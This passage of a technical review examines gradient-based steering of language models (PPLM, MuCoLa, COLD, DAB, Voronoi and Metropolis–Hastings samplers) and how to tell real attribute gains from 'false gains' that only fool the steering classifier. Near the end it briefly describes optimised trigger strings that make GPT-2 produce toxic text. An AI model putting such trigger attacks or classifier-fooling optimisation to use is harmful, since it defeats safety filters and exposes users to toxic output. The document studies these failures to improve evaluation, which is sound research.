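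Pulling the soft tokens towards a correct description of the task didn't help. It lowered accuracy by about 1.5% on average compared with training without the penalty, about the same as pulling them towards unrelated texts. On the two-way film reviews, the mismatch was easier to produce with larger models, as accuracy fell by 1.2% for the smallest GPT-2 and 0.2% for the largest. Very short prompts were an exception, and with four tokens the overlap with the unrelated text stayed below 60%.

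Khashabi and colleagues attribute the mismatch to nearest-word conversion, which turns every vector in the region around a word into that word. The language model receives the vector itself, however, and its many layers can respond very differently to two vectors in the same region.

Khashabi and colleagues point out that the problem also affects searches over word probabilities, because a weighted mix of words is a soft token. A method could find soft tokens that do a task well and whose nearest words are fluent, even though those words have nothing to do with the task. If an attribute classifier replaced the task, the soft tokens would score high but the fluent sentence would lack the attribute. However, they deliberately pulled their soft tokens towards unrelated text, so the experiment shows that such solutions exist near almost any text of reasonable length. It doesn't show how often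 a steering method would find one.

*Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts* (Ramati, Gottesman and Geva, 2024) introduced a better way to read soft tokens. The method copies the hidden states that soft tokens produce into a second run of the same model, which has examples of task descriptions to imitate. Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters often described the soft tokens' task correctly, for example as identifying whether a text's sentiment is positive or negative. The descriptions were more accurate when the soft tokens did the task better.

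This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because Ramati and colleagues used ordinary soft tokens, with no pull towards unrelated text, and their descriptions can't replace the soft tokens as a prompt. Their result does suggest that the vectors contain the information and that choosing the nearest words discards it.

Steering to a hidden state that no real text produces can therefore still strengthen the attribute in the generated text if the language model continues from that state, as it did with the malicious persona.

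## How can a real gain be told from a false one?

A gain is real if the finished text has more of the attribute than the language model would have produced without steering. Checking this requires unsteered text for comparison and a measure of the attribute other than the score that guided the steering, because steering raises that score whether or not the text has more of the attribute.

### Gradient steps and reranking in PPLM

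PPLM can use its attribute classifier to take gradient steps and to rank finished samples. Dathathri and colleagues tested these two uses separately and together on GPT-2. When reranking, they drew ten samples, discarded the repetitive ones and kept the one with the highest score. Otherwise, they drew one sample at a time.

Three raters compared each pair of texts from two variants side by side and marked which had the wanted attribute, or chose "both" or "neither". The majority decided. Raters also scored each text's fluency from 1 to 5. Texts steered for sentiment were also checked with a classifier trained on IMDB film reviews, a different dataset from the one used to train the steering classifier. The clickbait experiment steered text towards the style of attention-seeking headlines.

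| Variant | Sentiment: raters (%) | Sentiment: IMDB classifier (%) | Sentiment: perplexity | Sentiment: fluency | Clickbait: raters (%) | Clickbait: perplexity | Clickbait: fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-2 | 19.3 | 52.2 | 42.1 | 3.54 | 36.3 | 38.6 | 3.46 |
| Reranking only | 41.5 | 62.2 | 44.6 | 3.65 | 48.9 | 33.2 | 3.25 |
| Gradient steps only | 39.6 | 64.4 | 41.8 | 2.79 | 33.3 | 54.2 | 2.85 |
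| Both | 73.7 | 78.8 | 46.6 | 3.29 | 60.7 | 42.7 | 2.97 |

On average, the sentiment gain from gradient steps alone is real. Raters accepted twice as many texts as before, though fluency fell by three quarters of a point. But the gain came almost entirely from the positive target. The accepted share rose from 3.7% to 41.5% when PPLM steered toward positive sentiment, but only from 34.8% to 37.8% when it steered toward negative sentiment, where fluency also fell more.

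For clickbait, gradient steps alone brought no gain. The drop from 36.3% to 33.3% is a difference of four comparisons out of 135, so it is better read as no effect than as harm. The steps did change the text, since perplexity rose by 40% and fluency fell. A false gain is the likeliest explanation, because every step follows the gradient of the steering classifier's score. But the published results don't list that score before and after the steps, so they don't show whether it rose.

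Both experiments succeeded once reranking was added. With gradient steps and reranking together, raters accepted 60.7% of the clickbait texts, more than with reranking alone. The gradient steps must therefore have produced some texts with much more of the attribute, along with failures. The classifier could separate the two by scoring the finished text, even where its gradient had achieved nothing on average. Some of the improvement may come from the repetition filter, which is part of the reranking step.

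The IMDB classifier's percentages are not comparable with the raters' because the classifier must label every text positive or negative, whereas raters could answer "neither". By chance alone, it will assign the intended sentiment to about half of all unsteered texts. It also scored only 90 texts per variant, so its rise from 52.2% to 64.4% is a difference of 11 texts. The raters' percentages depend on what they compared a text with. PPLM's full method got 73.7% in this experiment, but 70.0% when raters compared its texts with one rival system's and 61.1% when they compared them with another's.

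### The potato experiment

PPLM's best-known failure has a different cause from a false gain, although it looks like one. Dathathri and colleagues generated texts about science that begin with "The potato" and changed only the step size.

| Step size | What GPT-2 wrote |
|---|---|
| No steering | Potato chips are a best-selling snack |
| 0.0001 | The potato is a tuber rich in iron and vitamins |
| 0.005 | The potato is an ancient crop, eaten raw or cooked |
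| 0.01 | Johns Hopkins researchers found a health risk in potatoes |
| 0.02 | Scientists traced the potato's taste to one gene |
| 0.04 | The potato has a structure called "electron spin resonance" |
| 0.05 | "Scientists experiment and experiment experiment experiment", and so on |
| 0.1 | "scientists at the lab experiment experiment experiment", to the end |

No trained classifier took part in this. The scorer was a list of 48 science words, among them "experiment", and the score was the logarithm of their combined probability of coming next:

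score = log Σ p(w), summed over the words w on the list

If the listed words together have a probability of 0.02, the score is −3.9. At 0.5 it is −0.7, and at 1, when the next word is certain to be on the list, it reaches its maximum of zero. A model that always writes a listed word such as "experiment", with no chance of writing anything else, therefore gets the maximum score.

An adversarial input exploits gaps in what a classifier learned from its training examples, and this scorer was never trained. Its input is a set of next-word probabilities, which is legitimate whatever has happened to the cache. The score was correct, since the listed words were very likely and GPT-2 did write them, but it was a crude stand-in for the topic. Dathathri and colleagues wanted a listed word to appear at least once in a passage, whereas the score favours one at every position. This is over-optimisation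 of a poor measure. The altered cache may well have been off-manifold too, and that may have made it harder for GPT-2 to leave the loop, but it didn't make the score wrong.

At moderate strength, the same word lists worked well. Over seven topics, gradient steps alone raised the share of texts that raters found on topic from 11.1% to 46.9%, while reranking alone raised it to 15.8%. Fluency fell from 3.60 to 3.39 with gradient steps alone. The texts often used related words that were not on the list, so at these strengths GPT-2 was doing more than repeating the list.

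### Scoring the finished text again

The test that needs the least compute is to run the attribute classifier on the decoded words and compare the score with its score for the altered vectors. A large drop means the gain was lost in decoding, as in the sentence-editing systems that sometimes returned the original sentence unchanged. PPLM's reranking includes this test, which takes one pass through the classifier.

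Comparing steered text with unsteered text matters as much as the second score. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) applied three steering methods, one of which used the direction of a trained classifier, to Qwen3 and SmolLM3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. With the instruction-tuned versions, most steered texts were indistinguishable from unsteered ones, although the methods had changed the hidden states. With the versions that had not been instruction-tuned, the same methods often introduced the wanted concept but made the text much less fluent.

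A second score from the same scorer can't reveal its own mistakes about real text, and it would give the potato text full marks.

### Classifiers trained on other data

A separately trained classifier should make different mistakes from the one used for steering. Kumar and colleagues used three such classifiers to evaluate texts that MuCoLa had steered to be positive. One was trained on film reviews, one on Yelp reviews and one on 15 datasets of opinions. MuCoLa used a constraint trained on the film reviews, one trained on the Yelp reviews, or both. The table gives the percentage of 20-token texts that each evaluator classified as positive.

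| Text from | Film-review evaluator | Yelp evaluator | 15-dataset evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-2 | 46.7 | 47.7 | 61.3 |
| MuCoLa, film-review constraint | 84.6 | 77.5 | 88.0 |
| MuCoLa, Yelp constraint | 83.0 | 83.6 | 83.0 |
| MuCoLa, both constraints | 93.7 | 91.0 | 96.0 |

For the film-review constraint, the seven-point gap between the first two evaluators probably reflects cues that signal praise in film reviews but not elsewhere. Kumar and colleagues found that, across the methods they compared, constraints trained on one dataset did worse with the evaluator trained on the other. They consider the third evaluator the most reliable because it had the most training data.

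The third evaluator gave the highest percentage for this constraint, 88.0%, but measured the smallest gain. It classified 61.3% of ordinary GPT-2's texts as positive, so it registered a rise of only 27 points, compared with 38 for the film-review evaluator and 30 for the Yelp evaluator. The higher starting point also limited how far its percentage could rise. As a share of the largest possible rise, the gains were 69% for the third evaluator, 71% for the film-review evaluator and 57% for the Yelp evaluator. The percentage after steering would not show these differences on its own. Even the Yelp evaluator, the least favourable of the three, measured a rise from 47.7% to 77.5%, so most of the gain does not depend on one dataset.

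Using both constraints raised the percentages from all three evaluators. A text then has to satisfy two classifiers trained on different reviews, so there are fewer ways to succeed by exploiting the errors of either. But the first two evaluators are then less independent, because each shares its training data with one of the constraints.

In the toxicity experiment, MuCoLa had to bring its own classifier's estimate of the probability of toxicity below 0.01. Kumar and colleagues checked the results with Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier from Jigsaw. It gave at least one of 25 continuations a toxicity score above 0.5 for 8.8% of the prompts, compared with 52.0% without steering, so here too most of the gain also appeared in a second classifier's scores. The remaining high scores mean that either the search sometimes missed its limit or the two classifiers disagreed strongly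 about some texts.

Classifiers trained on different data can still share a weakness. All three sentiment evaluators are BERT-family models trained on labelled opinions, and PPLM's IMDB classifier was trained on the same kind of text as its steering classifier. The relabelling experiments with images suggest that a second network often learns the same misleading features as the first.

### When toxicity scores and people disagree

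Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, including Dathathri, compared automatic toxicity scores with human judgement much more thoroughly in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021). They tested training-data filtering, output filtering, PPLM and combinations of these on a language model with 1.4 billion parameters. All of them reduced toxicity as measured by Perspective. When the model wrote without a prompt, PPLM lowered the chance that at least one of 25 texts would score above 0.5 from 16% to 5%, and all the methods together lowered it to zero after rounding.

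They then had people judge 300 texts from each version of the model, including many with high Perspective scores. The average human and Perspective scores agreed well, and raters found the versions with lower Perspective scores less toxic. But among texts that Perspective scored above 0.75, raters found far fewer toxic than the scores implied, and the discrepancy grew with the strength of the intervention. With the strongest interventions, raters judged most of the texts that Perspective rated as probably toxic to be harmless.

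This pattern could arise without any adversarial inputs, simply because toxic texts become rarer. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 texts are toxic, and that a classifier flags 80 of those and 2% of the harmless ones. It flags 98 texts in total, of which about 82% are toxic. If an intervention then replaces nine tenths of the toxic texts with harmless ones, the same classifier flags 8 of the 10 remaining toxic texts and about 20 harmless ones, so only about 29% of the texts it flags are toxic.

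Lowering the score further would then mostly mean removing harmless texts, which is a false gain. Welbl and colleagues found that 30.2% of the texts scoring above 0.5 from the model with the most heavily filtered training data contained the word "gay". They also used tweets in African-American English and in what they call White-aligned English as prompts. After filtering, Perspective flagged at least one continuation as toxic for 22% of the African-American English prompts and 14% of the White-aligned English ones, while human raters found similar, low levels of toxicity for both.

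Some errors also had technical causes. Perspective was trained on comments from online discussions but was scoring machine-written fragments. Cutting a text off after a fixed number of tokens can leave part of a word that happens to be an insult. Perspective's scores tended to agree more with the raters on longer texts.

A score can therefore correlate well with human judgement on average and still be unreliable for texts with extreme scores, and gradient steering pushes text towards those scores. A validation study should include many such texts, as this one did.

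### Perplexity and repetition

Perplexity does not measure the attribute, and it is an unreliable sign of whether steering has damaged the text. It rose sharply in PPLM's clickbait experiment but not in the sentiment experiment, even though raters noticed a larger loss of fluency in the latter.

Macocco and colleagues found a rank correlation of zero between average perplexity and average fluency ratings from a language model across 48 combinations of models and methods. Repetitive text can have low perplexity even when it is bad, because it is easy to predict. One model steered toward the concept "carrot" kept repeating "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot". Good writing can also have high perplexity, as when a model fine-tuned on sentences about socks described a sound as "Softly rustling fabric, like the whisper of a sock sliding across a drawer".

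The type-token ratio (the number of different words in a text divided by its total number of words) did much better, with a correlation of 0.81. It works because current steering methods often fail by repeating the concept. Macocco and colleagues doubt it would be as useful for methods that damage text in subtler ways.

Kumar and colleagues treat very low perplexity as a warning too, and rank methods by how close their texts' perplexity is to that of unsteered text. This catches repetition, but it would still pass PPLM's sentiment texts. Perplexity is more useful for choosing the strength of a single method. In tests on LLaMA-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, *A Coin Flip Per Token* sets the strength just below the point where perplexity and repetition rise sharply.

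The same paper acknowledges that relying on classifiers alone is a limitation, and one of its examples shows the risk. The unsteered model continued an angry chat message with a line about being depressed, which included a swear word. With steering, the line became "im so tired of this", and the toxicity score fell from 0.17 to about 0.0001. Neither line insults anyone, so the nearly two-thousandfold fall in the score corresponds to the loss of one swear word.

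### Human raters and language-model judges

Human raters come closest to measuring the attribute itself, but they often disagree. In Welbl and colleagues' study, agreement about toxicity was 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The order of the questions can also matter, because a rater who knows the target may forgive clumsy wording that contains it. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) describes a study of 296 texts that guards against this. Raters judge fluency from the text alone, then see the instruction and judge whether the text follows it, and finally see the concept and judge whether it is present. They can't change earlier answers.

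That study leaves out concepts such as punctuation marks and function words, because successful steering towards them looks just like damaged text. A reader could not tell, for example, whether a page of commas is a real gain.

Most recent work uses a language model as the judge, and several papers from 2026 compare such judges with people. Macocco and colleagues rated 1,200 texts themselves, without knowing which method had produced them, and compared their ratings with those of OLMo2-32B. Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.78 for the presence of the concept, 0.62 for fluency and 0.46 for following the instruction. For about one text in twenty, the model's and the human's ratings of the concept's presence were at opposite ends of the three-point scale.

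*Steering Without Breaking* (2026) reports a similar check on 100 texts from diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over several steps. The sample covered all five levels of fluency. The judge matched the human consensus on 99% of sentiment labels and 97% of topic labels, but on only 73% of fluency ratings. The two human annotators agreed with each other on fluency only 66% of the time. *MetaSteer* (2026) reports agreement of about 0.70 between GPT-4o-mini and one annotator on 50 texts. It also warns that steering research often uses the same model to generate outputs and evaluate them.

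Judges seem good at recognising sentiment or topic but less good at rating quality. They can therefore help detect false gains, which depend on whether the attribute is present. However, none of these checks focused on texts that an attribute classifier confidently mislabels. The K-Steering experiments did examine the cases with the widest gaps between classifier scores, and the judge disagreed with the classifier in a third of them.

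Even a perfect judge's ratings need to be compared with those from a suitable control. Yang and colleagues include one in their benchmark that shuffles the labels of the training texts and then computes a mean difference as usual. The resulting direction is unrelated to the concept, so if it raises the concept rating as much as the real direction does, the rise comes from disturbing the model. They also found that weak steering sometimes improved abilities unrelated to the concept. When they reversed some of the steering directions, those improvements disappeared or became losses, so the improvements weren't a general effect of small disturbances.

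### Distance from natural text

If false gains come from leaving the manifold, distance from it might reveal them without any judgement of the text. Nguyen and Luu used a distance of this kind in Textual Manifold-based Defense, their method of replacing a text's embedding with a close match from a generative model. For a text with embedding t, they draw a number of samples from the model, take the one nearest to t, called t̂, and compute

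d(t) = ‖t − t̂‖

They measured this distance from the manifold for three sets of film reviews: reviews that the generative model had not seen, the same reviews after an attack had swapped words to fool a classifier, and copies with equally many random synonym swaps. Only the attacked reviews were clearly farther from the manifold than the originals, so swapping words was not enough on its own to increase the distance. This result held for embeddings from BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet.

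The test has to be calibrated for each model, because the average distance for film reviews was about 3 with BERT's embeddings and 18 with RoBERTa's. The distance also depends on the generative model. A generative model that could represent only a single connected region gave larger distances, and a defence based on it stopped almost none of the attacks. Drawing more samples finds a closer match but doesn't necessarily improve the defence, perhaps because the extra samples include unlikely vectors that are themselves off the manifold.

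These results concern the embeddings of finished texts altered to fool a classifier. Nguyen and Luu did not test hidden states altered by steering. For those, a large distance from natural hidden states would be weaker evidence of a false gain, because successful steering also increases that distance.

### One text through all the tests

Dathathri and colleagues tried PPLM on topics that didn't match the opening words. With "space" as the topic and "The pizza" as the opening, GPT-2 generated text about a restaurant that would offer seating space, "including space for an outdoor space space, according to space listings". The scorer was a word list, so anyone can redo the scoring by hand.

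Scoring the pizza text with the same word list detects nothing wrong, because "space" is on the list and accounts for 10 of the text's 49 words. The text would score zero on a list without "space", since it contains none of the other 17 words, such as "planet", "orbit" and "moon". GPT-2's text for the same topic with the opening "The lake" passes this stricter test. It is factually absurd, but it discusses the surface of Mars and contains "planet", "Earth" and "moon". A trained topic classifier might also catch the pizza text, depending on how much it relies on the word "space".

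The paper gives no perplexity for single texts. Phrases like "space spaces" are hard to predict, but each repetition makes the next "space" easier to predict, so the text's overall perplexity could be ordinary. Its type-token ratio is 0.67, far above that of the text that endlessly repeats "experiment", so a check on this ratio would probably not flag it. A human reader sees at once that the text is about restaurant seating. The paper nevertheless includes it among samples described as fluent, sensible and true to their topic.

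Nobody has measured how far the hidden states were from natural ones. Dathathri and colleagues had to double or triple the usual step size for these mismatched subjects, so the hidden states behind the pizza text and the lake text were probably both unusually far from natural ones. A distance test would then flag both texts, although only the pizza text is a false gain.

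## Do fluency terms and projection onto real tokens prevent false gains?

Fluency terms penalise text with low probability under the language model, and projection replaces each altered vector with the embedding of a real token. Researchers added both because steering without them tended to produce garbled text. Both reduce the garbling, but neither measures whether the finished text has the attribute, so fluent text made of real tokens can still be a false gain.

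### PPLM's two fluency terms

PPLM ties the steered text to the original language model in two places. The first is a penalty on the changes to the cache. Let p(v) be the probability of the next word v with the unaltered cache, and p̃(v) its probability with the altered one. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is

KL(p̃ ‖ p) = Σ p̃(v) · log( p̃(v) / p(v) )

The KL divergence is zero when the language model gives the same next-word probabilities with the altered cache as with the original, and it grows as the altered cache makes previously unlikely words likely. Dathathri and colleagues multiply it by 0.01 and subtract it from the log of the classifier's probability before taking the gradient.

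With a weight of 0.01, the penalty is small. Suppose the altered cache raises one word's probability from 0.001 to 0.6 and scales the others down in proportion. The divergence is then about 3.5 and the penalty 0.035. A rise in the classifier's score from 0.50 to 0.52 is enough to offset this, even though the next-word distribution has changed drastically. If the classifier is already 98% certain, the same penalty outweighs any further gain, which can add at most 0.02 to the log-probability.

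The second term, geometric-mean fusion, acts after the last update. PPLM draws the next word from a blend of the two sets of probabilities:

q(v) ∝ p̃(v)^s · p(v)^(1−s)

With s = 1 the blend equals the steered probabilities, and with s = 0 it equals the original ones. Dathathri and colleagues found that values of s from 0.8 to 0.95 work well. The table compares two candidate words. Its weights are the products above, before PPLM rescales them to sum to one.

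| Exponent s | Weight of a word with 0.6 from the steered model and 0.001 from the original | Weight of a word with 0.3 from both |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 | 0.17 | 0.30 |

At s = 0.9, a word with almost no probability under the original model still ranks slightly ahead of one that is likely under both models. Fusion divides the steered probability by (p̃/p)^(1−s). At s = 0.9, it halves a word's weight only if steering has made the word 1,024 times as likely. The required factor is 32 at s = 0.8 and about a million at s = 0.95. Fusion therefore blocks some extreme choices but has little effect on moderate ones. A word that steering has made ten times as likely loses only a fifth of its weight at s = 0.9.

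Both terms compare next-word probabilities, so neither measures whether the cache is on the manifold. An altered cache could be far from any natural one and incur no penalty if it gave the same next-word probabilities. The terms also cover only the next word, but changes to the cache affect later words too.

Even with both fluency terms, gradient steps made PPLM's text less fluent in the sentiment and clickbait experiments, and for clickbait they didn't add the attribute. Dathathri and colleagues' ablation study turned only the gradient steps and reranking on and off, so it doesn't show how much worse the text would have been without the fluency terms.

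### Limiting the number of updates

PPLM can also limit how much it steers a text. In the word-list experiments, stopping the updates after twenty words reduced the repetition that large steps caused. With a word-list scorer, PPLM also changes the cache only for the five most recent tokens, so it alters each token's keys and values at most five times. Dathathri and colleagues found that this made the text more fluent. In this setting, PPLM also divides each gradient by the largest gradient length so far instead of the current one. This shortens the steps where a listed word is unlikely to fit, so the method doesn't force one in at every position.

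All three limits address over-optimisation of a word list, which involves no trained classifier to fool. With a trained classifier, PPLM updates the entire cache, and Dathathri and colleagues report early stopping only for word lists. Fewer or shorter steps should also keep the cache closer to natural caches when a classifier is used, but they would reduce true gains as well as false ones.

### COLD's filter

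COLD turns its final logits into text by choosing, at each position, the token with the highest logit among the language model's k most likely tokens given the words already chosen. Qin and colleagues warn that choosing from the whole vocabulary instead can produce text that lacks fluency, even though the energy contains a fluency term, because the other constraints compete with that term.

Qin and colleagues tested different values of k on a task in which GPT-2 XL fills in the missing middle of a story. People rated the results on a five-point scale.

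| k | Grammar | Fit with the ending | Fit with the beginning | Overall coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.38 | 2.88 | 3.99 | 2.92 |
| 5 | 4.27 | 3.04 | 3.71 | 2.87 |
| 10 | 4.09 | 3.09 | 3.84 | 2.94 |
| 50 | 3.95 | 3.07 | 3.62 | 2.87 |
| 100 | 3.80 | 3.03 | 3.54 | 2.84 |

Grammar got steadily worse as the list grew. Fit with the ending, the measure that depends most on the constraints, improved up to k = 10 and then levelled off. The comparison includes no unfiltered version, and even k = 100 excludes 99.8% of GPT-2's vocabulary, so the damage the filter prevents could be much larger than the table shows.

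The filter protects fluency by limiting how much the gradient search can affect the finished text. In their main experiment on this task, Qin and colleagues used k = 2 and a length of ten tokens. Apart from required keywords, which COLD adds to the list, the search can then lead to at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different texts, even though it adjusts about half a million logits over 2,000 steps. If the words that satisfied a constraint in the soft text aren't on the list, the finished text loses the gain, so the filter can produce a false gain while keeping the text fluent. Adding keywords to the list avoids this when the constraint is to use particular words, but an attribute such as positive sentiment has no fixed set of words to add.

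### Why MuCoLa projects after every step

Kumar and colleagues added projection to MuCoLa because most low-energy solutions were "garbled text" without it. They report this in a footnote that gives no numbers. The result is surprising at first, because the main term in MuCoLa's energy is −log P, where P is the language model's probability of the text. Garbled text has a very low probability, so its energy should be high.

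The language model's term was itself unreliable, because the model was computing it from vectors that don't belong to any token. Kumar and colleagues relate the garbled text to earlier findings that neural networks are not robust to changes in their input. The formula for P suggests another reason. Let h be the hidden state before a position and ẽ the vector at that position. Leaving out optional bias terms, MuCoLa uses

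P(ẽ) = exp(h · ẽ) / Σ exp(h · e(v)), summed over all words v in the vocabulary

When ẽ is the embedding of a real word, the numerator is one of the terms in the sum, so P can't exceed one. Other vectors have no such limit. Suppose the vocabulary has two words, whose embeddings have dot products of 2 and 0 with h. For the first word, P is 7.4/8.4, or 0.88. A vector in the same direction but twice as long has a dot product of 4, so P is 54.6/8.4, or 6.5. At three times the length, P is 48. The energy keeps falling as the vector gets longer, although no word has become more likely.

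Du, Amini and colleagues (2023), in *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation*, describe a related problem with a simplified version of COLD. A language model's energy defines a proper distribution over texts, but the same formula applied to all vectors may not, and a sampler can then drift off to infinity. A fluency term computed on altered vectors therefore doesn't reliably keep them near natural ones. Projection solves this problem because the classifier and the language model then process only real tokens.

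### Nonsense made of real tokens

Projection guarantees that every token is real, but not that the tokens form sensible text. Pynadath and Zhang (2025), in *Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing*, tested how reliably several methods could include a given keyword in generated text. MuCoLa included it every time, but its texts had an average perplexity of 475, and a separate classifier gave them an average probability of only 0.25 of being grammatical. COLD also included it every time, with a perplexity of 242. Two methods that generate text left to right included it about 99% of the time, with perplexities of 32 and 23.

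The constraint in that test measured word overlap, so the texts did contain the required words. Pynadath and Zhang point out that a text can also score well on keyword counts when the keyword adds no meaning. An attribute classifier that relies on certain words has the same weakness. Projection onto real tokens does not rule out false gains, since the reading-comprehension model became more confident when its question was reduced to "did", which is a real token.

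Attacks on text classifiers also use real characters and words. HotFlip, a 2018 attack, uses a gradient to estimate which replacement will most increase a classifier's loss. Dathathri and colleagues compare their own method, PPLM, which considers only the next token, to HotFlip and to a later attack on GPT-2 that searches for trigger strings. When they placed such strings before GPT-2's output, 63.6% of the texts were toxic on average, compared with 8% to 12% for ordinary prompts naming an ethnic or religious group. The triggers caused actual toxicity, so they are not false gains, but they show how strongly an optimised string of real tokens can affect a model. Steering with PPLM and a toxicity classifier lowered that average to 4.6%.

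Projection can also undo progress, because it restores the old token after any step too short to reach another one. Many small steps in a useful direction may then achieve nothing.

### Why the energy must be checked at real tokens

In theory, Langevin dynamics samples texts with probability proportional to exp(−E), where E is the energy, so low-energy texts should come up most often. Projection removes this guarantee. Du and colleagues explain that the gradients at the token embeddings don't determine how the tokens' energies compare.

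For example, suppose a vocabulary has two tokens, with embeddings −1 and +1, and the energy gradient is zero at both. MuCoLa then moves between them by random noise alone and spends half its time at each. This is correct if both energies are 0. But if the second token has an energy of 5, the first should appear about 148 times as often (e⁵). MuCoLa still spends half its time at each because it never compares the two energies.

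Du and colleagues tested this on a toy language model whose target distribution they could calculate exactly. COLD's samples followed a very different distribution from the target. MuCoLa's came close at some step sizes but did not match it at any. When they sampled from GPT-2, MuCoLa's energy fell at first and then settled at the wrong level.

A sampler can avoid the error by calculating the energy of the new text before moving to it. The standard procedure is Metropolis–Hastings. If q(x′|x) is the probability of proposing text x′ from text x, the sampler accepts the proposal with probability

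min{ 1, exp(E(x) − E(x′)) · q(x|x′) / q(x′|x) }

If the sampler rejects a proposed change, it keeps the old text. In the two-token example, where proposals are equally likely in both directions, it would accept a move to the worse token only 0.7% of the time. This check catches gains that disappear when vectors are converted to words, because it compares the energies of two texts made of real tokens.

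### Samplers built for discrete text

*Structured Voronoi Sampling* (Amini, Du and Cotterell, 2023) keeps the continuous movement but runs the classifier and language model only on real token embeddings. It divides the embedding space into cells, each containing the points closer to one token's embedding than to any other. A point can be anywhere in a cell, but the method calculates the energy and its gradient at that token's embedding. Small movements within a cell can add up because the method doesn't reset the point to the token's embedding after each step.

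The energy jumps at the border between two cells, and the method treats the jump like a physical barrier. The moving point has a momentum, and r is the part of it at right angles to the border. If the energy rises by ΔU, the point crosses only when

r² > 2ΔU

and loses momentum in doing so. Otherwise it bounces back. An energy rise of 5 requires r to be greater than about 3.2. Since the method draws each component of the starting momentum from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the point will seldom enter such a cell unless the gradient has sped it up.

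An exact version would also need the size of every cell, which would take too much computation in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Amini and colleagues assume all cells are the same size. Du and colleagues consider this unrealistic for actual language models, so the method still doesn't sample from exactly the intended distribution.

Du and colleagues' own main sampler, p-NCG, goes directly from one real token to another. It proposes new embeddings x′ with probability

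q(x′|x) ∝ exp( −½ ∇E(x) · (x′ − x) − (1/2α) · ‖x′ − x‖ₚᵖ )

The first term uses the gradient to estimate how much the energy would change. The second term makes distant tokens less likely because the estimate is accurate only nearby. The parameter α controls how far the sampler tends to move. The sampler then applies the Metropolis–Hastings check. A hybrid version starts with p-NCG, which can change many words at once, and later switches to changing one word at a time.

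Both groups tested their samplers using a version of GPT-2 trained on restaurant texts. The task was to produce texts about a given type of food, such as Italian or Japanese, and the groups measured success with a classifier not used for steering. "Langevin with cells" is Amini and colleagues' method without the barrier rule.

| Method | Correct type of food (%) | Perplexity | Different words as a share of all words |
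|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without steering | 12 | 5.1 | 0.40 |
| MuCoLa | 58 | 33.1 | 0.26 |
| Langevin with cells | 91 | 14.3 | 0.24 |
| Structured Voronoi Sampling | 92 | 13.9 | 0.22 |
| p-NCG | 96 | 6.8 | 0.23 |
| Hybrid of p-NCG and one-word changes | 99 | 5.2 | 0.20 |

Most of Amini and colleagues' improvement over MuCoLa came with the cells, since the barrier rule added only one percentage point. The hybrid sampler reached nearly every target with almost no increase in perplexity. These gains are probably real, because a separate classifier measured them and a text about Italian food usually says that the food is Italian. But perplexity was measured with the same GPT-2 that supplied part of the energy, and the share of distinct words fell by half.

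Sentiment was harder to steer. In Amini and colleagues' test, an outside classifier rated 55% of unsteered texts positive, compared with 66% of texts steered with MuCoLa and 84% with Structured Voronoi Sampling. Perplexity rose from 21 without steering to 33 with Structured Voronoi Sampling and 86 with MuCoLa. The share of distinct words fell from 0.40 to 0.14 with Structured Voronoi Sampling, a larger drop than in the restaurant test. Repeated praise could produce these numbers, but no human raters checked the texts for repetition. Du and colleagues tested steering only on types of food.

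Metropolis–Hastings also works without gradients. *Mix and Match* (2022) hides one word at a time, has a BERT model propose a replacement, and uses the Metropolis–Hastings check to accept or reject it. But when Qin and colleagues used this method to adapt story endings to a changed plot, it kept so much of the original ending that the result often didn't fit the new plot, which they attribute to the sampler getting stuck. *A Block Metropolis-Hastings Sampler for Controllable Energy-based Text Generation* (Forristal, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2023) avoids single-word changes by having a large language model propose a rewrite of the whole text at each step.

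### What correct sampling can't correct

With a correct sampler, the Bayes' rule argument for steering applies to finished texts again. Such a sampler would almost never produce the garbled string from the earlier soup example, which was 5,000 times less likely than "wonderful" under the language model.

A fluency term works well against a classifier score that has an upper limit, but much less well against one that has none. Many methods multiply the classifier's term in the energy by a weight to strengthen steering. If that term is the log of the probability, which can't rise above zero, going from a probability of 0.98 for "wonderful" to 0.9999 for the garbled string adds only 0.02, so the weight would have to exceed 400 before the garbled string became the more likely of the two. If the term is the logit, which has no upper limit, the same change raises it from 3.9 to 9.2, and a weight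 of 1.7 is enough.

A correct sampler also reproduces the classifier's mistakes about ordinary text. If the classifier gives fluent complaints with exclamation marks a high score, those complaints have low energy and the sampler should produce them often. Metropolis–Hastings corrects the sampler to match the distribution defined by the energy, but it doesn't ensure that low-energy text has the attribute.

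### Letting the language model write the words

Pynadath and Zhang's Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing (DAB) separates satisfying the classifier from writing fluent text. It starts with an ordinary text from the language model. At each position, it uses the classifier's gradient to choose a real token that should raise the score. These bias tokens may form nonsense, but they only guide the language model as it rewrites the text from left to right. During the rewrite, DAB penalizes tokens whose embeddings are far from that of the bias token at the same position. It repeats the two stages several times and returns the text with the best classifier score.

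The experiment compared DAB with MuCoLa, COLD and BOLT. BOLT, a 2023 method, also writes from left to right but is guided by continuous vectors. The table gives the average probability of positive sentiment according to the guiding classifier and two outside classifiers, one for Yelp reviews and one for film reviews.

| Method | Guiding classifier | Yelp classifier | Film-review classifier | Perplexity |
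|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuCoLa | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 34.8 |
| COLD | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 15.9 |
| BOLT | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 9.9 |
| DAB | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 11.8 |

DAB scored highest of the four methods on all three classifiers, with a perplexity close to BOLT's. LM-Steer, which uses a learned change to the word embeddings instead of a guiding classifier, matched DAB's score on the Yelp classifier (0.90) but had a perplexity of 72. DAB generated 23 tokens per second, compared with 9.5 for BOLT. BOLT's perplexity rose as its search went on, while DAB's stayed stable.

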